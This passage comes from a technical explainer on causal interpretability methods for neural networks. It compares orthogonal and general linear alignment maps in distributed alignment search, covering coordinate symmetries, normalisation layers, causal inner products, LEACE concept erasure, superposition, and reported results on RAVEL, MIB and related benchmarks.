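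To see why, take any invertible $W$ and give $V_1$ and $V_2$ separate blocks of coordinates, with selectors $D_1$ and $D_2$. The two projections are $P_1 = W^{-1} D_1 W$ and $P_2 = W^{-1} D_2 W$. No coordinate is in both blocks, so $D_1 D_2 = 0$ and therefore $P_1 P_2 = P_2 P_1 = 0$. If $V_1$ comes from one source and $V_2$ from another, both orders of intervention give

$$h' = h_b + P_1\,(h_{s_1} - h_b) + P_2\,(h_{s_2} - h_b)$$

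The values in two subspaces can be set independently as long as the subspaces share only the zero vector. With three or more subspaces, checking each pair isn't enough. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet only at zero, but setting the readings along two of them fixes the third. The general condition is that each subspace shares only the zero vector with the span of all the others.

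Independence does require right angles if every intervention is already an orthogonal projection. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) are 60 degrees apart. Starting from the activation (0, 0), setting the reading along (1, 0) to 1 gives the activation (1, 0). The reading along the other direction is now 0.5, and setting it to 0 moves the activation to (0.75, −0.43), which lowers the reading along (1, 0) to 0.75. In the opposite order, the activation ends at (1, 0). Two orthogonal maps from separate searches can interfere in this way even if each has an IIA of 1. But the interference comes from the choice of projection, so using it to justify orthogonal maps assumes the conclusion.

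### The same function with different angles

There is also a direct objection to reading anything into the angles. Suppose a linear layer produces $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix $U$, with no non-linear step in between. Choose any invertible matrix $T$. Multiply the weights and biases that produce $h$ by $T$, and replace $U$ by $U T^{-1}$. Since

$$U T^{-1}\,(T h) = U h$$

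the rewritten network gives the same output on every input. But a variable that the layer encoded along $u$ now lies along $Tu$, and the angles between such directions can be completely different.

The previous section's layer, for example, encodes variables $A$ and $B$ 45 degrees apart. If $T$ is the matrix that separates them, the rewritten layer stores $A$ in its first neuron and $B$ in its second. An orthogonal map can now swap $A$ exactly, which no orthogonal map could do before, although the network still computes the same function. Conversely, shearing a layer that has perpendicular encodings can make an orthogonal search fail.

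Every linear alignment map has an equivalent after the rewriting. If $W$ was the map for the old activations, $W T^{-1}$ is the map for the new ones, and the projection becomes $T P\,T^{-1}$. An intervention that produced $h'$ now produces $T h'$, which the new weights map to $U T^{-1} T h' = U h'$. Every intervention has the same effect on the output as before, so the best IIA over all linear maps stays the same. The best IIA over orthogonal maps can change, because $T P\,T^{-1}$ is usually not symmetric even if $P$ is.

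Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general rule. If rewriting the weights without changing the function can change whether a claim about activations is true, the claim is about one setting of the weights and not about the function. They sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible matrix preserves the containment of one subspace in another and the dimension of an intersection, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles.

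The change of coordinates $T$ also affects read and write directions differently. A write direction $w$ is a displacement of the activation, so it becomes $Tw$. A read direction $r$ must give the same reading as before, so it becomes $T^{-\top} r$, and the product $\langle r, w\rangle$ stays at 1. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting every read direction into a non-zero write direction gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates. The conversion requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. An orthogonal alignment map uses the same vector for reading and writing, so it relies on the ordinary Euclidean inner product. Researchers who train a linear classifier on activations and then add its weights to the activations as a steering vector rely on the same inner product.

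One can answer that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles between subspaces are facts about that trained network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that claiming more requires showing that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

### What normalisation layers change

The objection is weaker for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their layers read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream, and before each read the network normalises the vector. A common choice is RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained gain $g_i$:

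$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

The gains can be folded into the weights of the next layer, since both are linear operations. The remaining operation divides $h$ by a multiple of its length. A rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation as before.

A general matrix $T$ doesn't pass through the division so easily. To undo it afterwards, one would need a fixed matrix $B$ with

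$$\frac{B\,T h}{\|T h\|} = \frac{h}{\|h\|} \quad \text{for every } h$$

Then $BT$ would send every vector to a multiple of itself, which is possible only if $BT = cI$ for a single number $c$. So $\|Th\| = c\,\|h\|$, which means that $T$ is an orthogonal matrix times a scale factor and therefore preserves angles.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list the symmetries of each component of a transformer. They also show that LayerNorm, an older method that subtracts the mean as well, reduces to RMSNorm once the neighbouring weights absorb the subtraction and the gains. Whether angles have a fixed meaning therefore depends on where one reads the activation:

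| Where the activation comes from | Rewritings that preserve the function | Angles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer followed directly by another | Any invertible matrix | Can change |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains moved into the weights | Rotations, reflections, one overall scale | Fixed |
| Queries and keys in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | Can change |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | Can change |
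| Neurons after ReLU | Reordering, a positive scale for each neuron | Can change |
| Neurons after GELU | Reordering | Fixed |

An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which positions in the text to draw on, then collects vectors called values from those positions. Many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Yao and colleagues show that this limits how queries and keys can be changed without affecting the output. Each pair of coordinates can still be rotated and scaled separately, which is enough to change angles. Feed-forward layers apply a function such as ReLU or GELU to each neuron. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the angles but not the output.

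Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to align independently trained networks. They rotated the residual stream of one model to match another and reordered its neurons and attention heads. For Vision Transformers and GPT-2 models, they could then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other with little or no rise in loss. This is some indirect evidence that separate training runs arrive at similar geometry up to rotation, the kind of stability that Yao and colleagues ask for. However, they measured loss and not the angles between variables.

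Fixed angles can still be uninformative, because the linear layers that read the stream after normalisation can read $A$ from a slanted encoding as easily as from a perpendicular one. But normalisation gives a reason to prefer right angles. In the layer with encodings 45 degrees apart, the activation has length 1.85 when $A$ and $B$ have the same sign and 0.77 when they don't, so after RMSNorm the same value of $A$ is 2.4 times larger when the signs differ. With perpendicular encodings the length is always 1.41, so $B$ has no effect on the reading of $A$. This effect is probably weak in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, where two variables contribute only a little to the total length.

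### Linear maps as orthogonal maps with a learned inner product

The disagreement between the two classes of map is really about which inner product to use. Any invertible matrix has a polar decomposition

$$W = QS, \qquad S = (W^\top W)^{1/2}$$

in which $Q$ is orthogonal and $S$ is symmetric and only stretches, by positive factors along perpendicular axes. (This $S$ is unrelated to the shear in the earlier sections.) A linear alignment map therefore stretches the activation space and then rotates it.

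Instead of stretching the space, one can leave the activations alone and change how one measures them. Let $G = W^\top W = S^2$ and define a new inner product

$$\langle x, y\rangle_G = x^\top G\,y = \langle Wx, Wy\rangle$$

Under this inner product, $W$ preserves all lengths and angles. The range and kernel of $P$ are also perpendicular. If $u$ is in the range, $Wu$ is non-zero only in the first $k$ coordinates, and if $v$ is in the kernel, $Wv$ is non-zero only in the others, so $\langle u, v\rangle_G = 0$. For the layer with $A$ and $B$,

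$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (1,\,0)\;G \begin{pmatrix} 0.707 \\ 0.707 \end{pmatrix} = 0.707 - 0.707 = 0$$

The two encodings are 45 degrees apart by the Euclidean measure and 90 degrees apart by $G$.

A linear search generalizes an orthogonal search by learning the inner product matrix $G$ instead of fixing $G = I$. Finding that encodings are perpendicular under *some* inner product is therefore nearly uninformative, because any linearly independent set of encodings is perpendicular under some $G$. Training doesn't determine $G$ either, since mixing the coordinates inside a block changes $G$ without affecting any intervention. Right angles are informative only if the inner product comes from something other than the variables it separates.

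### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose such a source. They study the last step of a language model, which compares a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

Replacing $\gamma$ by $T\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by $T^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the training loss doesn't determine which inner product to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same freedom to put both kinds of vector in one space. If a normalisation layer with gains produces $\lambda$, the network's weights can't implement every $T$, but they can still rescale individual coordinates, which is enough to change angles.

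Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues adopt this as an additional principle, so citing their definition as evidence that networks keep separate variables perpendicular would be circular.

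Finding the inner product takes a further assumption. If one draws a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept should be uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Under this assumption Park and colleagues derive a family of possible inner products with $d$ free parameters. They have no principle for choosing among them and take the simplest:

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

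The covariance is over all words in the vocabulary. Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors (stretching the space until they vary equally in every direction) and then measuring ordinary angles.

The construction is structured like a one-dimensional linear alignment map. A concept's direction among the word vectors, $\bar\gamma$, acts as a read direction, because the log-odds between "queen" and "king" are proportional to $\lambda^\top \bar\gamma$. The matching write direction is $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, and moving $\lambda$ along it should change the concept without changing separable concepts. With the scaling that Park and colleagues choose for $\bar\gamma$, the dot product of the two directions is 1. An orthogonal map would need both to point the same way, which happens only if $\bar\gamma$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

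They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as verb tenses, plurals, capital letters and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product, though related concepts, such as the verb forms, had larger inner products. Moving $\lambda$ along the write direction for gender raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" against "king".

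The comparison with Euclidean angles was less clear. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the Euclidean inner product, which surprised Park and colleagues. They suggest that initialisation or an implicit effect of training might explain this. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not reflect the meaning of the concepts, but the causal one did.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles come from the whitening and the high dimension. They reran the code of a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which uses the same whitening. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The same pattern appeared for categories made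 of unrelated objects and for a random, untrained matrix of word vectors. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for $d = 4096$, so one should expect a cosine near zero even without any learned structure.

This criticism seems right about the angles, but it doesn't account for the steering results. It also affects the choice between alignment maps. If two encodings in a wide layer have a cosine of 0.016, an orthogonal map that reads along one of them picks up only 1.6% of any change in the other, which is negligible. In a layer of sixteen neurons, the typical cosine is 0.25, so the map picks up about 25%, which can matter. Real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions, so cosines in trained networks should usually be larger than these baselines.

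Park and colleagues did not study intermediate layers, where most alignment searches take place. A single orthogonal matrix with a block for each variable, like the one that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained for the equality task, makes the subspaces perpendicular by construction, so it cannot be used to measure the angles between them. A linear map can reveal other angles, but the angle depends on whether we measure the write directions or the read directions. For $A$ and $B$ above, the write directions are 45 degrees apart and the read directions 135 degrees apart. The write directions show how the layer encodes the variables, provided that the map has found the exact swap.

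### Why the best eraser is oblique

Researchers working on concept erasure have faced the same choice. They try to edit activations so that no linear classifier can recover a concept, such as gender, while changing the activations as little as possible. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that this reasoning doesn't apply to concept erasure.

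They first prove that a concept is linearly unrecoverable exactly when its covariance with every coordinate of the activation is zero. If $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances between activations and concept labels, a matrix $E$ erases the concept if and only if $E\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. This fixes which directions must be in the kernel of $E$ but leaves its range free. For centred activations with an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the choice with the smallest mean squared change is

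$$E = I - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula whitens the activation, finds the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back and subtracts it. The result is generally an oblique projection, and it is optimal even if one measures the size of the change by ordinary Euclidean length.

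For example, let $Z$ and $N$ be independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the two neurons hold $Z + N$ and $N$. Only the first neuron correlates with $Z$, so the orthogonal eraser sets it to zero and leaves $(0, N)$, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE computes $Z$ as the difference between the neurons and subtracts it from the first, which leaves $(N, N)$, for a mean squared change of 1. Both erase $Z$, but the orthogonal eraser also deletes a copy of $N$.

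Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that SAL damages other useful information and would have led them to overestimate how much the models rely on parts of speech. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the difference between oblique and orthogonal projections may not explain the whole gap.

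For a concept with two values, encoded along $u$, the part that LEACE subtracts has write direction $u$ and read direction $\Sigma^{-1}u / (u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u)$. Rewriting the activations with any invertible $T$ changes both directions in the way that preserves the edit, a property that orthogonal maps lack. Unlike DAS, LEACE uses only the statistics of the activations and labels, not what the network does with the activations. Oblique projections have not replaced orthogonal ones in this field. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which aims to block non-linear classifiers as well as linear ones, learns an orthogonal projection and combines it with an orthogonalised version of LEACE.

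### More features than dimensions

Everything so far assumes that a layer has enough dimensions for its variables. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than that, and write the activation as a sum

$$h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i\,u_i, \qquad m > d$$

in which only a few of the coefficients $x_i$ are non-zero on any one input. At most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to each other, so the features can't all be. A layer can still fit them in at nearly right angles, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$.

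Linear maps don't need right angles, but an invertible matrix still can't give each of more than $d$ features its own coordinate, because at most $d$ directions can be linearly independent. An exact swap of feature 1 needs $P u_1 = u_1$ and $P u_j = 0$ for every other $j$. If the other directions span the whole space, the second condition implies $P = 0$, which contradicts the first. The same problem arose with the three directions in a plane.

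Approximate swaps remain possible. If the directions are random and $n$ other features change by one unit each, the error in a reading along $u_1$ is typically about $\sqrt{n/d}$. With 50 such features in 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.11, which later layers could well tolerate. With four features in a layer of sixteen neurons, it is about 0.5.

A linear map can reduce this interference by tilting the read direction away from the features that cause most of it. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, the read direction with the least variance from other features is the one LEACE uses, $\Sigma^{-1}u / (u^\top \Sigma^{-1}u)$. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, $\Sigma$ is close to a multiple of the identity and this formula gives back $u$ itself, so an orthogonal map does just as well. A linear map has an advantage when the variable's encoding points partly along the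 encodings of a few other variables that often change along with it.

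## What orthogonal maps have recovered

The best-known DAS experiments all use orthogonal maps. The networks they study range from ones with sixteen neurons per layer to language models with eight billion parameters, and the scores range from barely above chance to perfect. Interpreting a score depends partly on how the map was found, so this section starts with the training procedure.

### Keeping the matrix orthogonal

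Gradient descent changes every entry of a matrix a little, and after one such step an orthogonal matrix is usually no longer orthogonal. The usual remedy is to train a different matrix and compute the orthogonal one from it. Take a matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$, so that the entries above the diagonal are the negatives of those below it, and let

$$W = \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots$$

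The transpose and inverse of $W$ are both $\exp(-A)$, so $W$ is orthogonal whatever numbers $A$ contains. In two dimensions, $A$ has a single free number, the rotation angle in radians. Setting it to 0.349 gives the 20-degree rotation $R$ that worked for the AND network. With more dimensions, $A$ has more free numbers, and gradient descent can change all of them without restriction.

Geiger and colleagues used PyTorch's ready-made version. A search on the equality task took 502 seconds. Trying 32 groups of adjacent neurons took 31 seconds, but there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and none of them includes rotated directions.

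The matrix exponential uses a lot of memory in wide layers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that training through it requires storing several copies of the matrix. Their matrix for a layer of 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million entries and fits on one A100 graphics card. A matrix covering ten text positions at once would have more than 1.6 billion entries, which they consider too large for that card. This is one reason researchers usually search one position at a time.

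*MIB* trains only the $k$ vectors that span the subspace, which takes less computation than training the full $d \times d$ matrix. If these vectors are the rows of a $k \times d$ matrix $V$, the projection is $P = V^\top V$, and the software only has to keep $k$ rows perpendicular and of length one. For $k = 128$ and $d = 4096$, $V$ has 524,288 entries, 32 times fewer than the full matrix. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report about 50 seconds of training per 1,000 interventions at this size on one A6000 card, compared with 35 seconds for learning which individual neurons to swap, with no rotation. Most of the training time is therefore probably spent running the language model, not keeping the vectors perpendicular.

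### Learning the subspace size

Both versions need a fixed $k$, and a layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 possible values. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains the size along with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of neighbouring coordinates with movable boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, and coordinate $i$ gets a weight between 0 and 1:

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

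Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a temperature. In each coordinate, the intervention takes a share $m_i$ from the source and the rest from the base. Because $m_i$ changes smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can adjust the boundaries.

Wu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1 during training. If the upper boundary is at 10, the second factor starts at 0.505 for coordinate 9 and 0.495 for coordinate 11, so the boundary hardly matters. By the end, the two values are 0.99995 and 0.00005. For evaluation, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1. The matrix $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(m)\,W$ that multiplies $h_s - h_b$ is always symmetric, but it becomes an orthogonal projection only after this rounding, because fractional weights copy only part of a coordinate.

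Boundless DAS needs the full matrix $W$ for its search because any row might end up inside the block. One search with 20,000 training pairs took about 1.5 hours on an A100, and all the experiments together took about two weeks on sixteen A100s. At the speed that Huang and colleagues report on a different card, the same number of training steps with $k$ fixed at 128 would take about 50 minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ too, but it suggests that Boundless DAS saves time only if one would otherwise try several values of $k$.

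In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the coordinates (roughly 200 to 400), and IIA held steady as the blocks shrank. The variables were true-or-false, and each could in principle fit in one dimension, so the learned size is not necessarily the smallest that would work.

### Equality in a small network

Orthogonal maps have succeeded most clearly on the hierarchical equality task. The scores below, from Geiger and colleagues, are the best of three runs on the training interventions, for the network with sixteen neurons per layer. $V_1$ is whether the two objects in the first pair are equal, and $V_2$ is the same for the second pair. Chance is about 0.5.

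| Hypothesised variables | $k$ per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ and $V_2$ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| $V_1$ and $V_2$ | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| $V_1$ and $V_2$ | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| $V_1$ only | 8 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of $x_1$ | 8 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, swapping the two equalities through an orthogonal map scores 1.00, whereas the best groups of neurons that a direct search found reached only 0.60. Searching for an orthogonal map fails for the rival "identity of $x_1$" model. That contrast is better evidence than the score of 1.00 alone, because it shows that an orthogonal map with sixteen dimensions can't fit every algorithm that solves the task.

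The results still depend on the number of directions per variable. With one direction each, 12% of the interventions fail. With eight, the two blocks fill the whole layer, leaving no coordinates for anything else. A network with 32 neurons per layer gives similar results, scoring 0.93 with two coordinates per variable and 0.99 with sixteen.

The poor results in the second and third layers may be what one should expect if the network follows the algorithm. Suppose a layer has already compared $V_1$ with $V_2$ and retains only the answer. A base with the answer True could then have two equal pairs or two unequal pairs. Replacing $V_1$ should have opposite effects in these two cases, but the activation no longer distinguishes them, so no map could get both right. Real layers may retain traces of the earlier variables, and the 32-neuron network reaches 0.67 in its second layer. Sutter and colleagues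 later repeated the experiment with non-linear maps, which can use such traces in ways that a rotation can't.

In the table, the best run of the separate search for $V_1$ reached only 0.90, probably not because of a limit in the network. Training for both variables included interventions on one variable at a time, so the first block of the perfect map for both is itself a nearly perfect eight-dimensional map for $V_1$. Unless the two searches used different networks, which the set-up gives no reason to think, the separate search could have found that block, and gradient descent missed it.

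### A perfect score for a relation between words

Another experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows that a score of 1.00 also needs checking. They trained BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and half of the examples contain a negation that reverses the answer. One variable in the high-level model is whether the first of the two differing words entails the second. In layer 9, an orthogonal map with $k = 256$ swaps this variable and the presence of negation with an IIA of 1.00.

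The researchers then froze the map and trained a second rotation inside the 256-dimensional block for entailment. Half of that block was enough to swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. So the block appears to hold the two words rather than their relation. IIA alone can't distinguish the two cases, because copying both words from the source has the same effect on the output as copying the relation between them.

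For the equality network, the same test gave 0.51, which is chance level. An orthogonal map could find no usable copy of $x_1$ in the network's block for $V_1$, which supports the claim that the network computes equality at that point.

### A price check in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned to follow instructions. Unlike the small network, which had learned one task from scratch, Alpaca had no training specific to the task they gave it. They asked it to answer yes if a price was between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of the answers right.

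They compared four high-level models that each solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA on new interventions across all the layers and text positions they tried, alongside the score of a random rotation.

| Hypothesised variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Price is above the lower bound; price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
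| Midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds, as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two causal models with boundary checks have an IIA at or above Alpaca's own accuracy, which is possible because an intervention can correct a mistake. The IIA of the other two is less than halfway from the random rotation's score to Alpaca's accuracy. At layer 10, the boundary checks are strong at one position shortly after the price and weak at the next four, and in later layers they reappear at the final position. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca computes them early and later copies them to the position where it produces its answer. The scores for the other two variables are spread over all positions without much pattern.

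A matrix with 16.8 million entries could easily overfit, but their tests on new prompts are good evidence that it didn't. They trained a map on prompts with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, froze it, and applied it to prompts with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first set and 0.95 on the second. They also put irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." The two-boundary map still had an IIA of 0.83, close to Alpaca's accuracy of 0.84 on those prompts. IIA was also 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", and the pattern across layers changed mainly in the last few, where the model computes the output word.

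In a language model with the same architecture but random weights, Boundless DAS reached 69% IIA at one position in the first layer, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. On the new prompts, the same map scored 0%. The search had found a direction that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing the cases. It could equally well find one that pushed towards "dog" and "give".

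Geiger and colleagues had seen a related effect in small random networks with a 16-dimensional input. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in narrow layers, but it could in layers orders of magnitude wider than the input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The narrow-layer results seem to support that, but the wide-layer results suggest the opposite. Language models have wide layers, so testing on new prompts matters.

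### Changing one attribute of a city

The price task tested only whether an intervention changed an answer correctly. RAVEL also tests whether the intervention leaves unrelated knowledge intact. Its prompts ask about attributes of an entity, such as a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Suppose the base prompt is about Paris and the source prompt is about Tokyo. Swapping the subspace for "continent" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", but if the prompt asks which language people in Paris speak, the answer should still be "French".

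Huang and colleagues measure the two requirements separately. *Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source's value. *Iso* is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average.

A useful baseline, which is easy to overlook, is to do nothing. That gives an Iso close to 100% and a Cause close to 0, for an overall score of nearly 50. Replacing the whole activation also does badly, for the opposite reason. The results for Llama2-7B, in percent, need to be read against this:

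| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both requirements | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. DAS clearly beats both, but its lead over doing nothing is only about seven points. Ordinary DAS training does not require the map to leave other attributes unchanged. For cities not seen in training, DAS had a Cause of 73% and an Iso of only 51%. Swapping the "country" subspace affected other attributes the most, changing the answers about them 70% of the time.

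The loss for the last row of the table also covers these cases, using training pairs with prompts about other attributes and the unchanged answer as the target. For cities, Iso rose from 51% to 90%, while Cause fell from 73% to 57%. The map remained orthogonal, so the gain in Iso came from better training pairs and not from a wider class of maps.

The extra training doesn't always help. For the past tense of new verbs, it raised Iso from 12% to 88% but lowered Cause from 92% to 1%. The resulting map preserves the other attributes by changing almost nothing, so it is hardly better than no map. The average of the two scores doesn't show this, so one has to look at both.

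Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, and 512 or 2,048 dimensions gave the best balance for most attributes. Results also varied by layer. For the "country" subspace, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and features from the earliest layers didn't generalize to new cities at all.

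Some pairs of attributes, notably country with language and latitude with longitude, remained entangled under every supervised method. There are at least two possible explanations. Changing a city's country may also change what the model infers about its language, in which case no intervention at that point in the network could separate them. Or the model may encode the two attributes along directions that aren't perpendicular, in which case an orthogonal map would mix them, though a general linear map could separate them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every method in it except the sparse autoencoder uses an orthogonal matrix.

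### Comparison across tasks and models

Until 2025, most comparisons of this kind covered one family of tasks. RAVEL is about entities, and *CausalGym* by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) is about linguistic tasks. *MIB* covers several tasks and newer models, and its baselines include an orthogonal version of DAS.

Two of the benchmark's tasks are multiple-choice. MCQA has simple questions whose answers are in the prompt, and ARC has school science questions. The high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. The benchmark separates these two variables by its choice of source prompts. Suppose the base labels its options A to D, the source labels them Q to T, and the right answer in the source is the second. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer B, while swapping in its letter should make the network answer R. If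 the source had used the same letters as the base, both interventions would have predicted B, and a map for one variable could have been mistaken for a map for the other.

The next table gives IIA in percent for the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. The first number is the average over layers, and the one in brackets is for the best layer.

| Task and variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
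|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, letter | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| ARC, position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC, letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| RAVEL, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
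| RAVEL, language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |

DAS has the best average in every row. It also has the best average for the larger Llama-3.1 on these three tasks, and for Qwen-2.5 on MCQA, the only one of the three the benchmark tested it on. However, no method convincingly found the carry variable in two-digit addition in Gemma-2.

In the best layer, the ranking of methods sometimes changes. Replacing the whole activation gives 100% for the letter in both multiple-choice tasks, which is higher than DAS. This reveals little about the network, because in some layer the final position must hold the letter the model is about to produce, and replacing the whole activation copies that letter too. The position of the answer is a harder test because it matters only until the model looks up the letter. On this variable in Gemma-2, DAS scores higher than neurons by nine points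 on MCQA and eight on ARC.

Swapping a group of neurons uses an orthogonal projection, as does swapping principal components or the whole activation. With the right subspace size and perfect training, DAS would at least match all three, so the limits of orthogonal maps can't explain the rows where neurons beat it. If DAS scores 97 where neurons score 99, the gap comes from the subspace size, the optimisation or noise.

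Small gaps may well be noise. *MIB* reports single runs, and its MCQA training set has only about 100 examples. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which compares a newer method with DAS at equal subspace size, repeated one MCQA measurement three times and found a spread of ±0.9 points. Each test pair counted for 0.8 points.

For RAVEL the benchmark asks about the target attribute in half of the prompts, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. Seen this way, DAS separates "continent" fairly well but "country" only weakly. The last task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The variables are the name and position of the subject, John, in the attention heads of GPT-2. The measure is the squared error in a difference between two output scores, so lower is better:

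| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.24 | 2.45 |
| Name | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.82 |

DAS helps noticeably with the name and hardly at all with the position. *MIB* attributes the general advantage of DAS to supervision, since it is the only method compared that learns its directions from the high-level model. The others take directions from elsewhere and then select among them. The benchmark therefore supports learning directions from the high-level model, but it provides no evidence that they should be orthogonal, because it has no baseline with an unrestricted invertible matrix.

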